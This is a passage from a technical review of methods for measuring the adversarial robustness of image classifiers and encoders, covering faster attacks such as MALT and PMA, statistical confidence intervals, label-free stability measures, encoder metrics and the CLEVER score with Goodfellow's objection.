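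For a linear classifier, this score is the exact distance to the other class in the L2 norm. Under an L∞ budget, the correct divisor is the sum of the absolute gradient differences, so the score is only a guide even for a linear model. In a neural network, the gradient also changes as the image moves. Melamed and colleagues moved images to the edge of the budget in 100 small steps and found that the gradient changed very little in random directions but noticeably more in the direction an attack would take. They argue that the ranking computed at the clean image still holds well enough to choose targets.

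MALT scores the 100 classes with the highest outputs, which takes 100 backward passes, and then runs only targeted APGD, against the nine with the best scores. An image that survives the attack takes 1,900 passes in total, about a fifth of AutoAttack's number. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead did not change one model's robust accuracy of 59.84%, so there seems to be little reason to score more than 100.

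On nine adversarially trained models from RobustBench, MALT gave a robust accuracy equal to AutoAttack's or up to 0.07 points lower. The difference was at most seven images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and three out of 5,000 on ImageNet, so MALT's main benefit is speed. In timed runs, it was 4.9 to 5.2 times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times faster on CIFAR-100. The speedup was smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's early attacks succeeded on more of the images, so it ran its slower later attacks on fewer of them.

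MALT helps less on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine wrong classes. AutoAttack already tries all nine, so a better ranking can only change their order. The rest of the saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which is risky if the model might be masking its gradients. I expect MALT to overestimate the robustness of a model like Xiao and colleagues', on which Square Attack did much better than the DLR attack.

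### The probability margin attack

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, kept to a single run of PGD and changed the loss. Their probability margin attack (PMA) raises this quantity:

PM = p_max − p_y

Here p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and p_max is the highest probability that it gives to any wrong class. The loss becomes positive when the model is wrong. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two simpler ones:

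∇PM = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first part pushes the correct class down and the second pushes the leading wrong class up. At the start p_max is usually small, so the attack mostly pushes the correct class down. As one wrong class gains probability, the attack focuses more on pushing that class up.

PMA takes 100 steps. The first 25 use only one of the two probabilities, to find a good starting point, and the other 75 use the full loss. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and shrinks towards zero. Xie and colleagues also tried splitting the 100 steps into five separate runs. With so few steps available, this weakened the attack, raising measured robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the six models they tested.

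On 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, PMA's robust accuracy was never more than 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and both attacks ranked the models in the same order within each dataset. PMA takes only 200 passes per image. In the worked example it would take 1.8 million passes, or 3% of the original total.

Xie and colleagues also report that PMA takes 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Their table lists 718 for PMA and 22,328 for AutoAttack on one ImageNet model and one graphics card. The caption gives the unit as seconds, which would make the times 12 minutes and 6.2 hours. The table does not give the number of images, but the surrounding text suggests 10,000. At that speed, AutoAttack would need about 26 days per model for a million images, or about four months for the five models Xie and colleagues wanted to test. They estimated several months,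 so the caption's unit is probably correct.

However, the agreement with the worked example is partly luck. AutoAttack left only about 17% of that model's predictions unchanged, so relatively few images reached the attacks that take the most computation. Based on the pass counts alone, PMA should have taken roughly a tenth of AutoAttack's time. Other differences between the two programs must have reduced its time further, and the 3% may not hold for other models or code.

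Their count of AutoAttack's work, 4,900 attack steps, is also hard to reconcile with the 9,727 passes above. Part of the difference is the unit, since one step takes two passes in APGD, three in FAB and one in Square Attack. But the default settings add up to 6,900 steps, and their paper does not explain why its count is 2,000 lower. Running Square Attack for 3,000 steps instead of 5,000 would give exactly 4,900, but that explanation is only a guess.

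Like cross-entropy, PMA's loss has no usable gradient when a model is extremely confident, so multiplying a model's outputs by 1,000 would make the attack fail. This weakness does not show up with these 29 models.

The two-attack version, PMA+, adds targeted APGD with the DLR loss, which does not have this problem. PMA+ gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. Xie and colleagues say it takes 25% of AutoAttack's time. They publish no timings, but the figure is plausible because a surviving image takes 2,000 passes, 21% of AutoAttack's 9,727.

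Even much larger collections of attacks reduce measured robust accuracy only slightly further on most models. When 16 other attacks were added to PMA, robust accuracy on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models was only 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure. It was 0.99 points below on the tenth, a model that mixes the outputs of two classifiers.

### Sharing out a fixed number of steps

Another approach is to fix the total computation and choose how to divide it among images. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that drops images that look hard to break and gives their remaining steps to others. This saves passes on the images that would otherwise use the most. But a dropped image counts as robust, so the method can overestimate robust accuracy if it drops images too soon.

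Xie and colleagues tested this attack with a limit of 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 models. On six of them, it left robust accuracy 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than PMA did. The seventh model's figures are identical to another model's in the table, which looks like a copying error. The comparison is also rather harsh on this attack, because a limit of 100 steps leaves few steps to redistribute.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds the list of attacks automatically. The procedure starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of steps breaks the most additional images per step. It stops when no addition helps or when the total number of steps reaches a limit. The procedure requires running all the candidate attacks on labelled images first, so it saves computation only if the finished list is reused for many evaluations.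 The list may also work better on the model used to build it than on others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) checks for this by keeping some models out of the selection and testing the finished ensembles on them, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

### Dropping attacks and cutting steps

Many people run only some of the attacks in AutoAttack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their CrossMax voting rule on ensembles of ten small networks, they used only the two APGD attacks. They reported 17 times the robust accuracy of an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 6/255. Leaving out Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was a poor choice here because CrossMax can make gradients less useful and both APGD attacks depend on them. Leaving it out is much safer on an ordinary adversarially trained model.

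Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, combined three shortcuts to test a new final layer for existing robust models. The evaluation left out FAB, cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 and, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, used 25% of the test images. Wang took the first two shortcuts from an earlier paper's code. If the rest of AutoAttack ran as usual, they reduced the passes for an image that survived every attack from 9,727 to 5,800. Cutting the steps saved only 1,200 passes per surviving image, while using a quarter of the images cut the total computation by 75%.

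Wang says that the resulting figures are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, because some borderline images survive the shorter attack. The published numbers are less regular than that. Xie and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on four of the same models:

| Model | Full AutoAttack | Wang's shorter evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues (2023) | 70.70% | 71.3% |
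| CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues | 67.75% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues (2023) | 42.68% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues | 39.20% | 38.6% |

A weaker attack should not lower robust accuracy on the same images, so the last result is probably due to which images were sampled. The choice of images affects robust accuracy here at least as much as shortening the attack does.

Wang argues that the error does not affect comparisons because every model went through the same evaluation. This claim is untested, and I doubt that it is safe in general. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran both 10-step PGD and AutoAttack on three robust ImageNet models, and PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 1.8, 3.1 and 5.0 points. Errors that differ this much can change the ranking of models with similar scores. As Wang acknowledges, the new final layer is also harder to attack through its gradients,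 so a shorter attack could favour it. Wang tries to prevent this by also attacking smoother versions of the model.

If there is time for only a short attack, it helps to show how much the result depends on the number of steps. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reports PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps alongside AutoAttack. The three PGD runs together take 160 passes per image. If robust accuracy is still falling between 20 and 50 steps, the attack has not finished. Another reasonable compromise is to use AutoAttack for the main results and 100-step PGD for the curve over many budgets, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did.

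### Testing fewer images

Using fewer images is usually the better shortcut. A weak attack makes robust accuracy too high by an unknown amount, whereas a random sample of images can err in either direction, and the likely size of the error is easy to calculate. If p is the measured robust accuracy and n the number of images, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a robust accuracy of 60%, with the average number of passes per image from the worked example, this gives:

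| Images | 95% interval | AutoAttack passes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | ± 8.5 points | 0.8 million |
| 1,000 | ± 3.0 points | 6 million |
| 2,500 | ± 1.9 points | 15 million |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point | 60 million |

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images per model, which gives a confidence interval of about ±3 points for a single model's robust accuracy near 60%. Halving that interval would take four times as many images. A thousand images are enough to separate a model at 60% from one at 45%, but not to rank models on a leaderboard where neighbouring models differ by half a point.

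The images need to be a random sample. The first thousand in a file may all come from a few classes, and the formula doesn't account for the error this causes. It also doesn't account for differences between training runs of the same model. *FastAT Benchmark* measures those differences by training each model three times and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

### Comparing two models on the same images

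When two models are tested on the same images, the confidence interval for the difference in their robust accuracy can be much narrower than the interval for each model alone. Some images are easy for almost every model, and others are hard for almost all of them. If a sample contains many hard images, both scores fall and the difference hardly changes.

Suppose that model A survives on 600 of 1,000 images and model B on 570. If each model had its own random sample, the difference would be 3 points with an interval of ±4.3, so the evaluator couldn't tell which was better. Now suppose that the images are the same and the results are as follows:

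| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 550 | 50 |
| A fails | 20 | 380 |

The 930 images on which the models agree do not affect the difference. Only the other 70 matter. With b images on which only A survives and c on which only B does, the interval for the difference is approximately:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

This gives a difference of 3 points ± 1.6, which is enough to conclude that A does better under this attack. The interval is narrower when the models agree on more images. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 490 images and the interval would be back to ±4.3.

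The same calculation helps judge small published improvements. On CIFAR-100, Wang reports that the new final layer raised one model's robust accuracy from 42.7% to 43.1%, which is about 10 of the 2,500 images. If the two versions disagreed on 100 images, the interval would be ±0.8 points and the improvement could easily be due to chance. If they disagreed on only 12, the interval would be ±0.3 points and the improvement would probably be real. The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the two percentages, so evaluators should save and publish the result for each image.

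## Measuring robustness when there are no labels

If the test images have no labels, an evaluator can use the model's own prediction on each unmodified image instead, both to guide the attack and to score the result. This measures the stability of the predictions rather than robust accuracy.

Using the model's prediction in place of the label changes nothing on images the model classifies correctly, because the two are the same. A standard evaluation counts misclassified images as failures before the attack starts and runs no passes on them. An evaluator without labels can't tell which images are misclassified, so the attack has to run on them too, and they count as robust if the attack doesn't change the wrong prediction.

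*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example. The model's answer on the altered input must differ from its answer on the original (used for stability), from the true label of the original (used for robust accuracy), or from the true label of the altered input. Only the third definition always identifies a real mistake, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that evaluators usually have no labels for altered inputs. The three definitions agree if small changes never alter the true label and the model is right about every original. Evaluators keep the changes small enough to meet the first condition, but hardly any model meets the second.

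### The bounds on robust accuracy

An input counts toward robust accuracy only if the model's prediction is both correct and stable. Write A for clean accuracy, S for stability and R for robust accuracy. Then:

max(0, A + S − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(A, S)

R cannot exceed the share of correct predictions or the share of stable ones. It is lowest when the wrong predictions and the unstable ones fall on different inputs, because both shares are then subtracted in full. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, state the lower bound in terms of errors. The error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share of unstable predictions. That share can be measured without labels, and they used this to train robust models on unlabelled images.

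In the four-point example, A and S are both 75%, so R must be between 50% and 75%. It is 50% because the misclassified point and the unstable point are different. If they were the same point, R would be 75%.

The gap between the two bounds is never larger than the model's clean error rate, so stability is most informative for accurate models. If clean accuracy is 95% and stability is 70%, robust accuracy is between 65% and 70%. If clean accuracy is 70% with the same stability, robust accuracy could be from 40% to 70%.

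The more stable of two models may not have the higher robust accuracy. Suppose model P has a clean accuracy of 90% and a stability of 70%, while model Q has 80% and 75%. P's robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%, and Q's is between 55% and 75%, so either could be higher.

A classifier that always gives the same answer is 100% stable but useless. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines a label-free measure of robustness as the average change to an input needed to alter the prediction. It excludes constant classifiers because no change would alter their predictions. An evaluator can detect these classifiers without labels by counting how often the model predicts each class. This check would miss a classifier that gives varied but wrong answers.

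Measuring stability with an attack gives only an upper bound on its true value, as it does for robust accuracy. A + S − 1 is therefore a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy only if S comes from a proof.

### Using a few hundred labels

An evaluator who can label only a few images should choose them from the stable ones, where the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, because robust accuracy is stability multiplied by the share of stable predictions that are correct. Suppose an attack on 10,000 unlabelled images leaves 7,000 predictions unchanged, and the model is right on 360 of 400 stable images labelled at random. Robust accuracy is then about 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%, with a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points. Labelling 400 of the 10,000 images at random and attacking only those would give ±4.7 points. The narrower interval requires many more passes through the model, but these are often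 easier to get than labels.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) writes the same product the other way round. It reports the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correctly classified under attack, and multiplies that share by clean accuracy to get robust accuracy. On the four points, the share is two out of three, or 67%, so robust accuracy is again 0.75 × 0.67 = 50%. One classifier can thus have a "robustness" of 75%, 67% or 50%, depending on which inputs the evaluator counts, so readers comparing figures from different papers need to check that the definitions match.

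### A million unlabelled images

Xie and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, and they called stability "relative robustness". They started from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, and removed icons and other pictures with no real content, along with placeholders for missing images. To remove outliers, they computed each remaining picture's local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the data varies in around a point. They kept the million pictures whose values were closest to the median and called the result CC1M.

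They attacked the top five ImageNet models on RobustBench with 100 steps of their own attack, PMA. Stability was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on CC1M, and the ranking of the models changed. AutoAttack was too slow for the full set, so they also compared attacks on a random subset of 10,000 pictures. The table sets those results beside the models' robust accuracy on ImageNet:

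| Model | ImageNet robust accuracy, AutoAttack | CC1M stability, PGD on cross-entropy | CC1M stability, PMA | CC1M stability, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 58.31% | 29.46% | 17.40% | 16.64% |
| Swin-L | 57.26% | 20.66% | 16.54% | 16.30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.42% | 20.26% | 16.92% | 16.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 55.86% | 22.76% | 18.00% | 17.58% |
| Swin-B | 54.30% | 22.24% | 16.64% | 16.54% |

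A weak attack distorts stability just as it distorts robust accuracy. Plain PGD puts MixedNUTS, which combines two classifiers, almost seven points ahead of the rest, but AutoAttack removes that lead.

Most of the new order is uncertain because, with 10,000 pictures, each stability figure has an interval of about ±0.7 points, and four of the five AutoAttack figures are within half a point of each other. The main advantage of using a million pictures is that the interval shrinks to about ±0.07 points.

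Xie and colleagues describe the fall from 59% to 19% as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. The source of the images is a much more likely explanation. Their number can't be the reason, because the random subset of 10,000 gave equally low figures. Every ImageNet test picture shows something from one of the 1,000 classes that the models know, but the CC1M pictures weren't chosen to fit those classes. When a picture fits none of them, a model may give several classes similar scores, and a small change is then enough to alter its prediction. Such a picture has no correct class, so we learn little about safety from an unstable prediction.

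To address this mismatch, they ran a further test with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP picked a caption for each picture from a batch of 32, so the captions served as labels. It chose correctly for 73.74% of unmodified pictures, but for only 21.16% after the attack with a budget of 1/255 and 5.45% with 3/255. This shows that CLIP is easy to attack on these pictures, but it doesn't explain why the five models' stability fell, because CLIP is not one of them and there is no CLIP result on ImageNet for comparison. A better test would pick out the CC1M pictures that clearly show an ImageNet class and measure the five models' stability on those alone.

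A model's stability on one set of images poorly predicts its stability on another. An evaluator who measures stability on unlabelled pictures from a company's own cameras shouldn't combine it with clean accuracy on ImageNet, because the bounds hold only if both figures come from the same kind of images.

### Encoders, which have no classes

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and other people build classifiers on top of it. The encoder itself predicts no class, so even stability is undefined. Its weaknesses still matter, because an attacker who has a public encoder can alter a picture of a cat until its representation resembles a dog's, and may fool a private classifier built on that encoder without access to the classifier.

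Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, adapt PGD to encoders by replacing the loss with a distance between representations. Write g(x) for the representation of x and d for the distance. The update is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ d( g(xₜ), g(x) ) ) )

The attack pushes the representation as far as possible from that of the original image x. The search has to start from a random point near x because at x the distance is zero and its gradient gives no useful direction. The targeted version instead reduces the distance to another image's representation.

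A distance means little on its own, because one encoder may spread its representations much more widely than another. The proposed measures therefore compare distances between representations from the same encoder. In the table, a and b are two unmodified images, a* is a after the untargeted attack, and a→b is a after an attack that moves its representation towards b's.

| Measure | Definition | Better when |
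|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile | Share of pairs of unmodified images that are no further apart than a* and a | Lower |
| Relative quantile | Distance from a→b to b, divided by the distance from a to b | Higher |
| Breakaway risk | Probability that a* is closer to a random other image than to a | Lower |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Share of attacked images whose nearest unmodified image is their own original | Higher |
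| Overlap risk | Share of pairs in which b→a is closer to a than a→b is | Lower |
| Adversarial margin | Distance from a to b→a minus distance from a to a→b, divided by the distance from a to b | Higher |

Suppose a representation is a single number, with image a at 0 and image b at 10. If the attacks move a to 4 and b to 7, the relative quantile for a is 6/10, and the adversarial margin is (7 − 4)/10 = 0.3. If stronger attacks move a to 6 and b to 3, the margin becomes (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3, and the pair counts toward overlap risk because the two representations have passed each other.

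These measures need no labels, but they still require white-box access and a full attack. For breakaway risk, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 25 steps per image, or 50 passes. For overlap risk, they used 10 steps on each image of a pair, or 40 passes per pair. Gradient masking can make these attacks fail, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska added a measure that uses random noise instead of gradients. It gives a probabilistic guarantee on the size of the region that contains at least half of the representations of noisy copies of an image.

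None of the seven encoders tested, all based on the common image network ResNet50, was best on every measure. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk, at 34%, but the highest breakaway risk, at 0.414%. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, at 0.039%, but even that rate means that in a collection of a million images, about 390 other images are closer to the attacked picture than its own original is. As a result, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0.1% or less for all seven encoders.

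Some of the differences come from unfinished attacks. The budgets were 0.05 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255 and 26/255, but each step moved a pixel by only 0.001. At the smaller budget, the universal quantile of the encoder PixPro was 14% after 5 steps and 86% after 10. After 50 steps, it was 99.9% for all seven encoders. Doubling the budget lowered PixPro's five-step figure to 11%, which would mean a weaker attack, but a thorough search can't do worse with a larger budget. The five-step figures therefore mostly reflect how far the search had got.

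### Checking the label-free measures against a classifier

To see whether the measures predict anything about classification, Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear classifier on each encoder's representations, using ImageNet labels. They then paired pictures of cats and dogs that this classifier classified correctly, and used only the encoder to attack each picture towards the other in its pair. The impersonation rate is how often these attacks fooled the classifier.

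They ran the check before and after training two encoders, MOCOv2 and MOCOv3, for ten more passes through the data with label-free attacks. They generated the training attacks in three ways, so the "after" columns give ranges:

| | MOCOv2 before | MOCOv2 after | MOCOv3 before | MOCOv3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 4.4–9.6% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000–0.049% | 0.230% | 0.285–0.406% |
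| Accuracy of the linear classifier | 67.4% | 57.2–60.2% | 68.6% | 65.3–67.9% |
| Impersonation rate, 3 steps | 34.2% | 15.2–18.9% | 21.0% | 22.7–38.3% |
| Impersonation rate, 10 steps | 62.8% | 54.6–60.1% | 52.4% | 75.1–77.5% |
| Impersonation rate, 50 steps | 76.4% | 71.8–76.2% | 90.2% | 95.4–95.6% |

For MOCOv2, the measures correctly show an improvement but greatly exaggerate it. Overlap risk fell from 92% to zero, while a 50-step attack fooled the classifier almost as often as before. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that the changes that fool the classifier now look more like features of the other animal, so a person checking the images could notice them. They also report that the retrained encoders had higher certified accuracy, up to three times the original at large radii.

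MOCOv3 is the more worrying case. Overlap risk fell to less than a sixth of its former value and most of the other measures improved, but the impersonation rate rose at every number of steps. An evaluator who relied on overlap risk would have chosen the encoder that was easier to exploit. Breakaway risk rose with the impersonation rate in this case, but it is no better as a general guide. Across the seven ResNet50 encoders, the rank correlation with the 10-step impersonation rate, calculated from the published figures, is −0.29 for breakaway risk and 0.54 for overlap risk. Seven encoders are too few to show that either correlation differs from zero.

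These disagreements arise partly because the measures count every movement of the representation, including movements that the classifier ignores. The measures also share a weakness with stability, which is that a useless encoder can score well. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has a breakaway risk and an overlap risk of zero and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 100%. The universal quantile, however, takes its worst value, 100%, because all the distances are zero. Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend also reporting the accuracy of a linear classifier, which would reveal such an encoder but requires labels.

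### Reporting correctness and stability separately

Even with labels, robust accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails because its predictions are wrong or because they are unstable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the clean and robust accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench and compares their clean accuracy with that of undefended models. In the table, the first three columns of percentages divide the test images into those the average model gets wrong without an attack, those it gets wrong only under attack, and those it gets right even under attack. The last two columns give the difference in clean accuracy from an undefended model, in percentage points.

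| Test | Models | Wrong without an attack | Lost only under attack | Robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.5% | 34.1% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 8.2% | 15.4% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 33.4% | 34.5% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 26.9% | 26.4% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

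Average robust accuracy is 21 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. The attack changes almost the same share of all images from correct to incorrect on both datasets, about 34%, and nearly all of the difference comes from images that the models get wrong even without an attack. Robust accuracy alone could easily lead someone to conclude that the CIFAR-100 models were much more sensitive to attack.

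Stability alone would be just as incomplete. Given the CIFAR-100 averages, stability could be anywhere from 32% to 66%, depending on how many wrong predictions are stable. At 66%, an evaluation without labels would give a figure about twice the robust accuracy.

The gap to the best undefended model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robust training, because that model usually has a better architecture too. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 models and used a related architecture for another 94. On CIFAR-100, restricting the comparison to the ten exact matches reduces the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The accuracies of the undefended models come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, so small differences are unreliable. Only two robust models had a higher clean accuracy than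 their matched undefended model, each by about 0.4 points.

Bunzel deliberately doesn't combine clean and robust accuracy into one score. Any such score contains an assumption about how often attacks happen. If a fraction q of inputs are attacked with the full budget, the model's overall accuracy is (1 − q)A + qR. Suppose that the undefended model has a robust accuracy of zero, and write G for the size of its lead in clean accuracy. The robust model is then better overall only when:

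q > G / (G + R)

The average figures for the same architecture give a threshold of about 12% of inputs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 35% on CIFAR-100. A spam filter might well face attacks that often, but a program that sorts holiday photographs probably would not. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so a lower threshold may be right if mistakes caused by an attacker do more damage than ordinary ones.

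## Estimating robustness from a model's slope and margin

The label-free measures for images and encoders still need an attack. Most attack-free scores replace the attack's search with a calculation based on the margin, the gap between the model's outputs for its chosen class and the runner-up. An attacker must shrink the margin to zero to change the answer. If each unit of change to the input can shrink the margin by at most a fixed amount, the attacker needs a change at least as large as the margin divided by that amount.

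### The margin-over-slope bound

Write g(x) = z_c − z_j for the lead of the predicted class c over another class j. Let L be the steepest slope of g anywhere in the region that the attacker can reach. For every change δ within that region:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/L, so no smaller change can put class j ahead. An attacker may aim for any class, so the bound for the whole model is the smallest of these distances:

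distance to the nearest change of answer ≥ min over j ≠ c of (z_c − z_j) / L_j

In the linear example with weights (2, −1), the point (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 0.8. Moving both coordinates by one unit changes the score by at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the attacker has to move them by at least 0.8/3, or about 0.27, to bring the score to zero. This distance is exact for a linear classifier. The slope is measured differently depending on the norm of the budget. Under an L∞ budget, it is the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of its absolute values. Under an L2 budget, it is the gradient's ordinary length, which is √5 here and gives an L2 distance of 0.8/√5, or about 0.36.

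A neural network's slope varies from input to input. MALT divides the margin by the slope at the unmodified image, which is good enough for choosing targets but gives no guarantee. Suppose the margin is 1 and the slope is 0.5 close to the image but rises to 4 at a distance of 0.1. Dividing by the slope at the image gives a distance of 2, but the margin reaches zero at 0.34. Dividing by the steepest slope gives 0.25, which is a valid lower bound.

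The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope within a region. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), computing it exactly is NP-complete, and the steepest slope over all possible inputs is usually too high to give a useful bound. Attack-free scores therefore estimate the local value.

### Why slope alone cannot rank models

Dividing all the outputs of the linear classifier by ten changes neither its decisions nor the distance to any adversarial example. But its slope falls from 3 to 0.3 and its margin at (0.5, 0.2) falls from 0.8 to 0.08, so the new version would look ten times as robust if we ranked models by slope, and less robust if we ranked them by margin. The ratio of margin to slope stays at 0.27, just as the distances stay the same.

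Training methods produce outputs on very different scales, so a difference in slope between two models can easily reflect output scale rather than robustness.

### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

The best-known score of this kind is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed as a measure that does not depend on any attack. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still presents it as the extreme-value approach to the problem. For one image and one target class, CLEVER works as follows:

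1. Compute g(x), the lead of the predicted class over the target class.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image, and compute the norm of the gradient of g at each.
3. Keep only the largest norm in this batch.
4. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper end point as the steepest slope.
6. Divide g(x) by that slope. If the result is greater than R, report R, because the samples give no information about slopes further away.

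For the untargeted score, CLEVER repeats this for every other class and keeps the lowest result.

The fit is there because the largest slope in a finite sample will usually be lower than the true maximum. Extreme-value theory allows only three families of distribution for the maxima of large batches, and the reverse Weibull family is the one that suits a quantity with an upper limit. Its cumulative distribution is:

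G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^k ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

Here a is the upper limit, and b and k set the spread and shape. Suppose the largest of the 500 maxima is 19, but the way they thin out suggests a limit of 20. With a lead of 6, the score is 6/20 = 0.30 instead of 6/19 = 0.32.

A statistical test rejected the fit for fewer than 7% of the images on every network that Weng and colleagues tried. But a good fit describes only the sampled slopes. Weng and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged), the gradient is constant within each of a finite number of regions. The chance of sampling a region is proportional to its volume. A very steep region with almost no volume is therefore unlikely to be sampled, although an attack that follows the gradient might find it.

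The sampling radius is another weakness. Weng and colleagues set R to 5, while the Carlini–Wagner attack typically found adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks at L2 distances below 1. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. Uniform sampling therefore measures slopes at a distance of about 5 from the input and almost never near the adversarial examples.

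### What CLEVER costs, and whether it needs labels

CLEVER computes 512,000 gradients for each image and target class, which takes about a million passes through the model. That is about 105 times AutoAttack's maximum of 9,727 passes per image. An untargeted CLEVER score on CIFAR-10 repeats the procedure for each of the nine incorrect classes.

Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually give a reasonably accurate score. Using 50 batches reduces the number of passes to 102,400, which is still more than ten times AutoAttack's worst case. They measured 5.0 seconds per batch for ResNet-50 on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, scoring 1,000 images with 50 batches and one target class each would take almost three days. CLEVER therefore does not save computing time, and the only argument for using it is that it does not depend on attacks.

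CLEVER doesn't need labels, because it starts from the predicted class. Like stability, it estimates how far an image is from getting a different prediction, whether or not the current one is right. Weng and colleagues did use labels in their tests, to skip misclassified images.

### How CLEVER compares with an attack

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, so a valid lower bound can never exceed it. These are the average L2 results on 100 ImageNet images with random target classes:

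| Network | Distance found by Carlini–Wagner | CLEVER score | Images on which CLEVER exceeds the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

On 23% of the images for Inception-v3, the score is too high to be a lower bound, because the attack found an adversarial example at a smaller distance. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small.

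The order is more worrying for someone comparing models, because CLEVER ranks the three networks in exactly the reverse order of the attack. With the least likely class or the runner-up as the target, both methods rank the same network as most robust but order the other two differently. The attack's own order is also uncertain, because the attack distances in the table are close together and come from few images. Under the L∞ norm with random targets, the average CLEVER score is 0.002 for all three networks, so it doesn't distinguish them.

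### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the score fails for the same reason that gradient attacks do. His example takes an ordinary, fragile network and rounds its input up to the next of c levels before the network sees it:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

With 255 levels, the rounding hardly changes the image. But the rounded value stays constant between one level and the next, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zeros, as it would if the outputs never changed. In the linear example, rounding the inputs this way would raise the score at (0.5, 0.2) from 0.27 to the cap, R = 5, although the nearest adversarial example would still be about 0.27 away.

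CLEVER's theory assumes that the slope has a finite limit, which a staircase function violates because it jumps between steps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the assumption. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost certainly miss them.

For images, the ramps would have to be extremely narrow, because nearly all the sampled values would have to miss them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion. If some samples hit a ramp, CLEVER records a very steep slope and underestimates robustness instead of overestimating it. Ramps that take up less than a billionth of each step are too narrow for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, except for pixel values very close to zero. The plain staircase is therefore the practical threat, while the version that meets the theory's assumption is mostly of mathematical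 interest.

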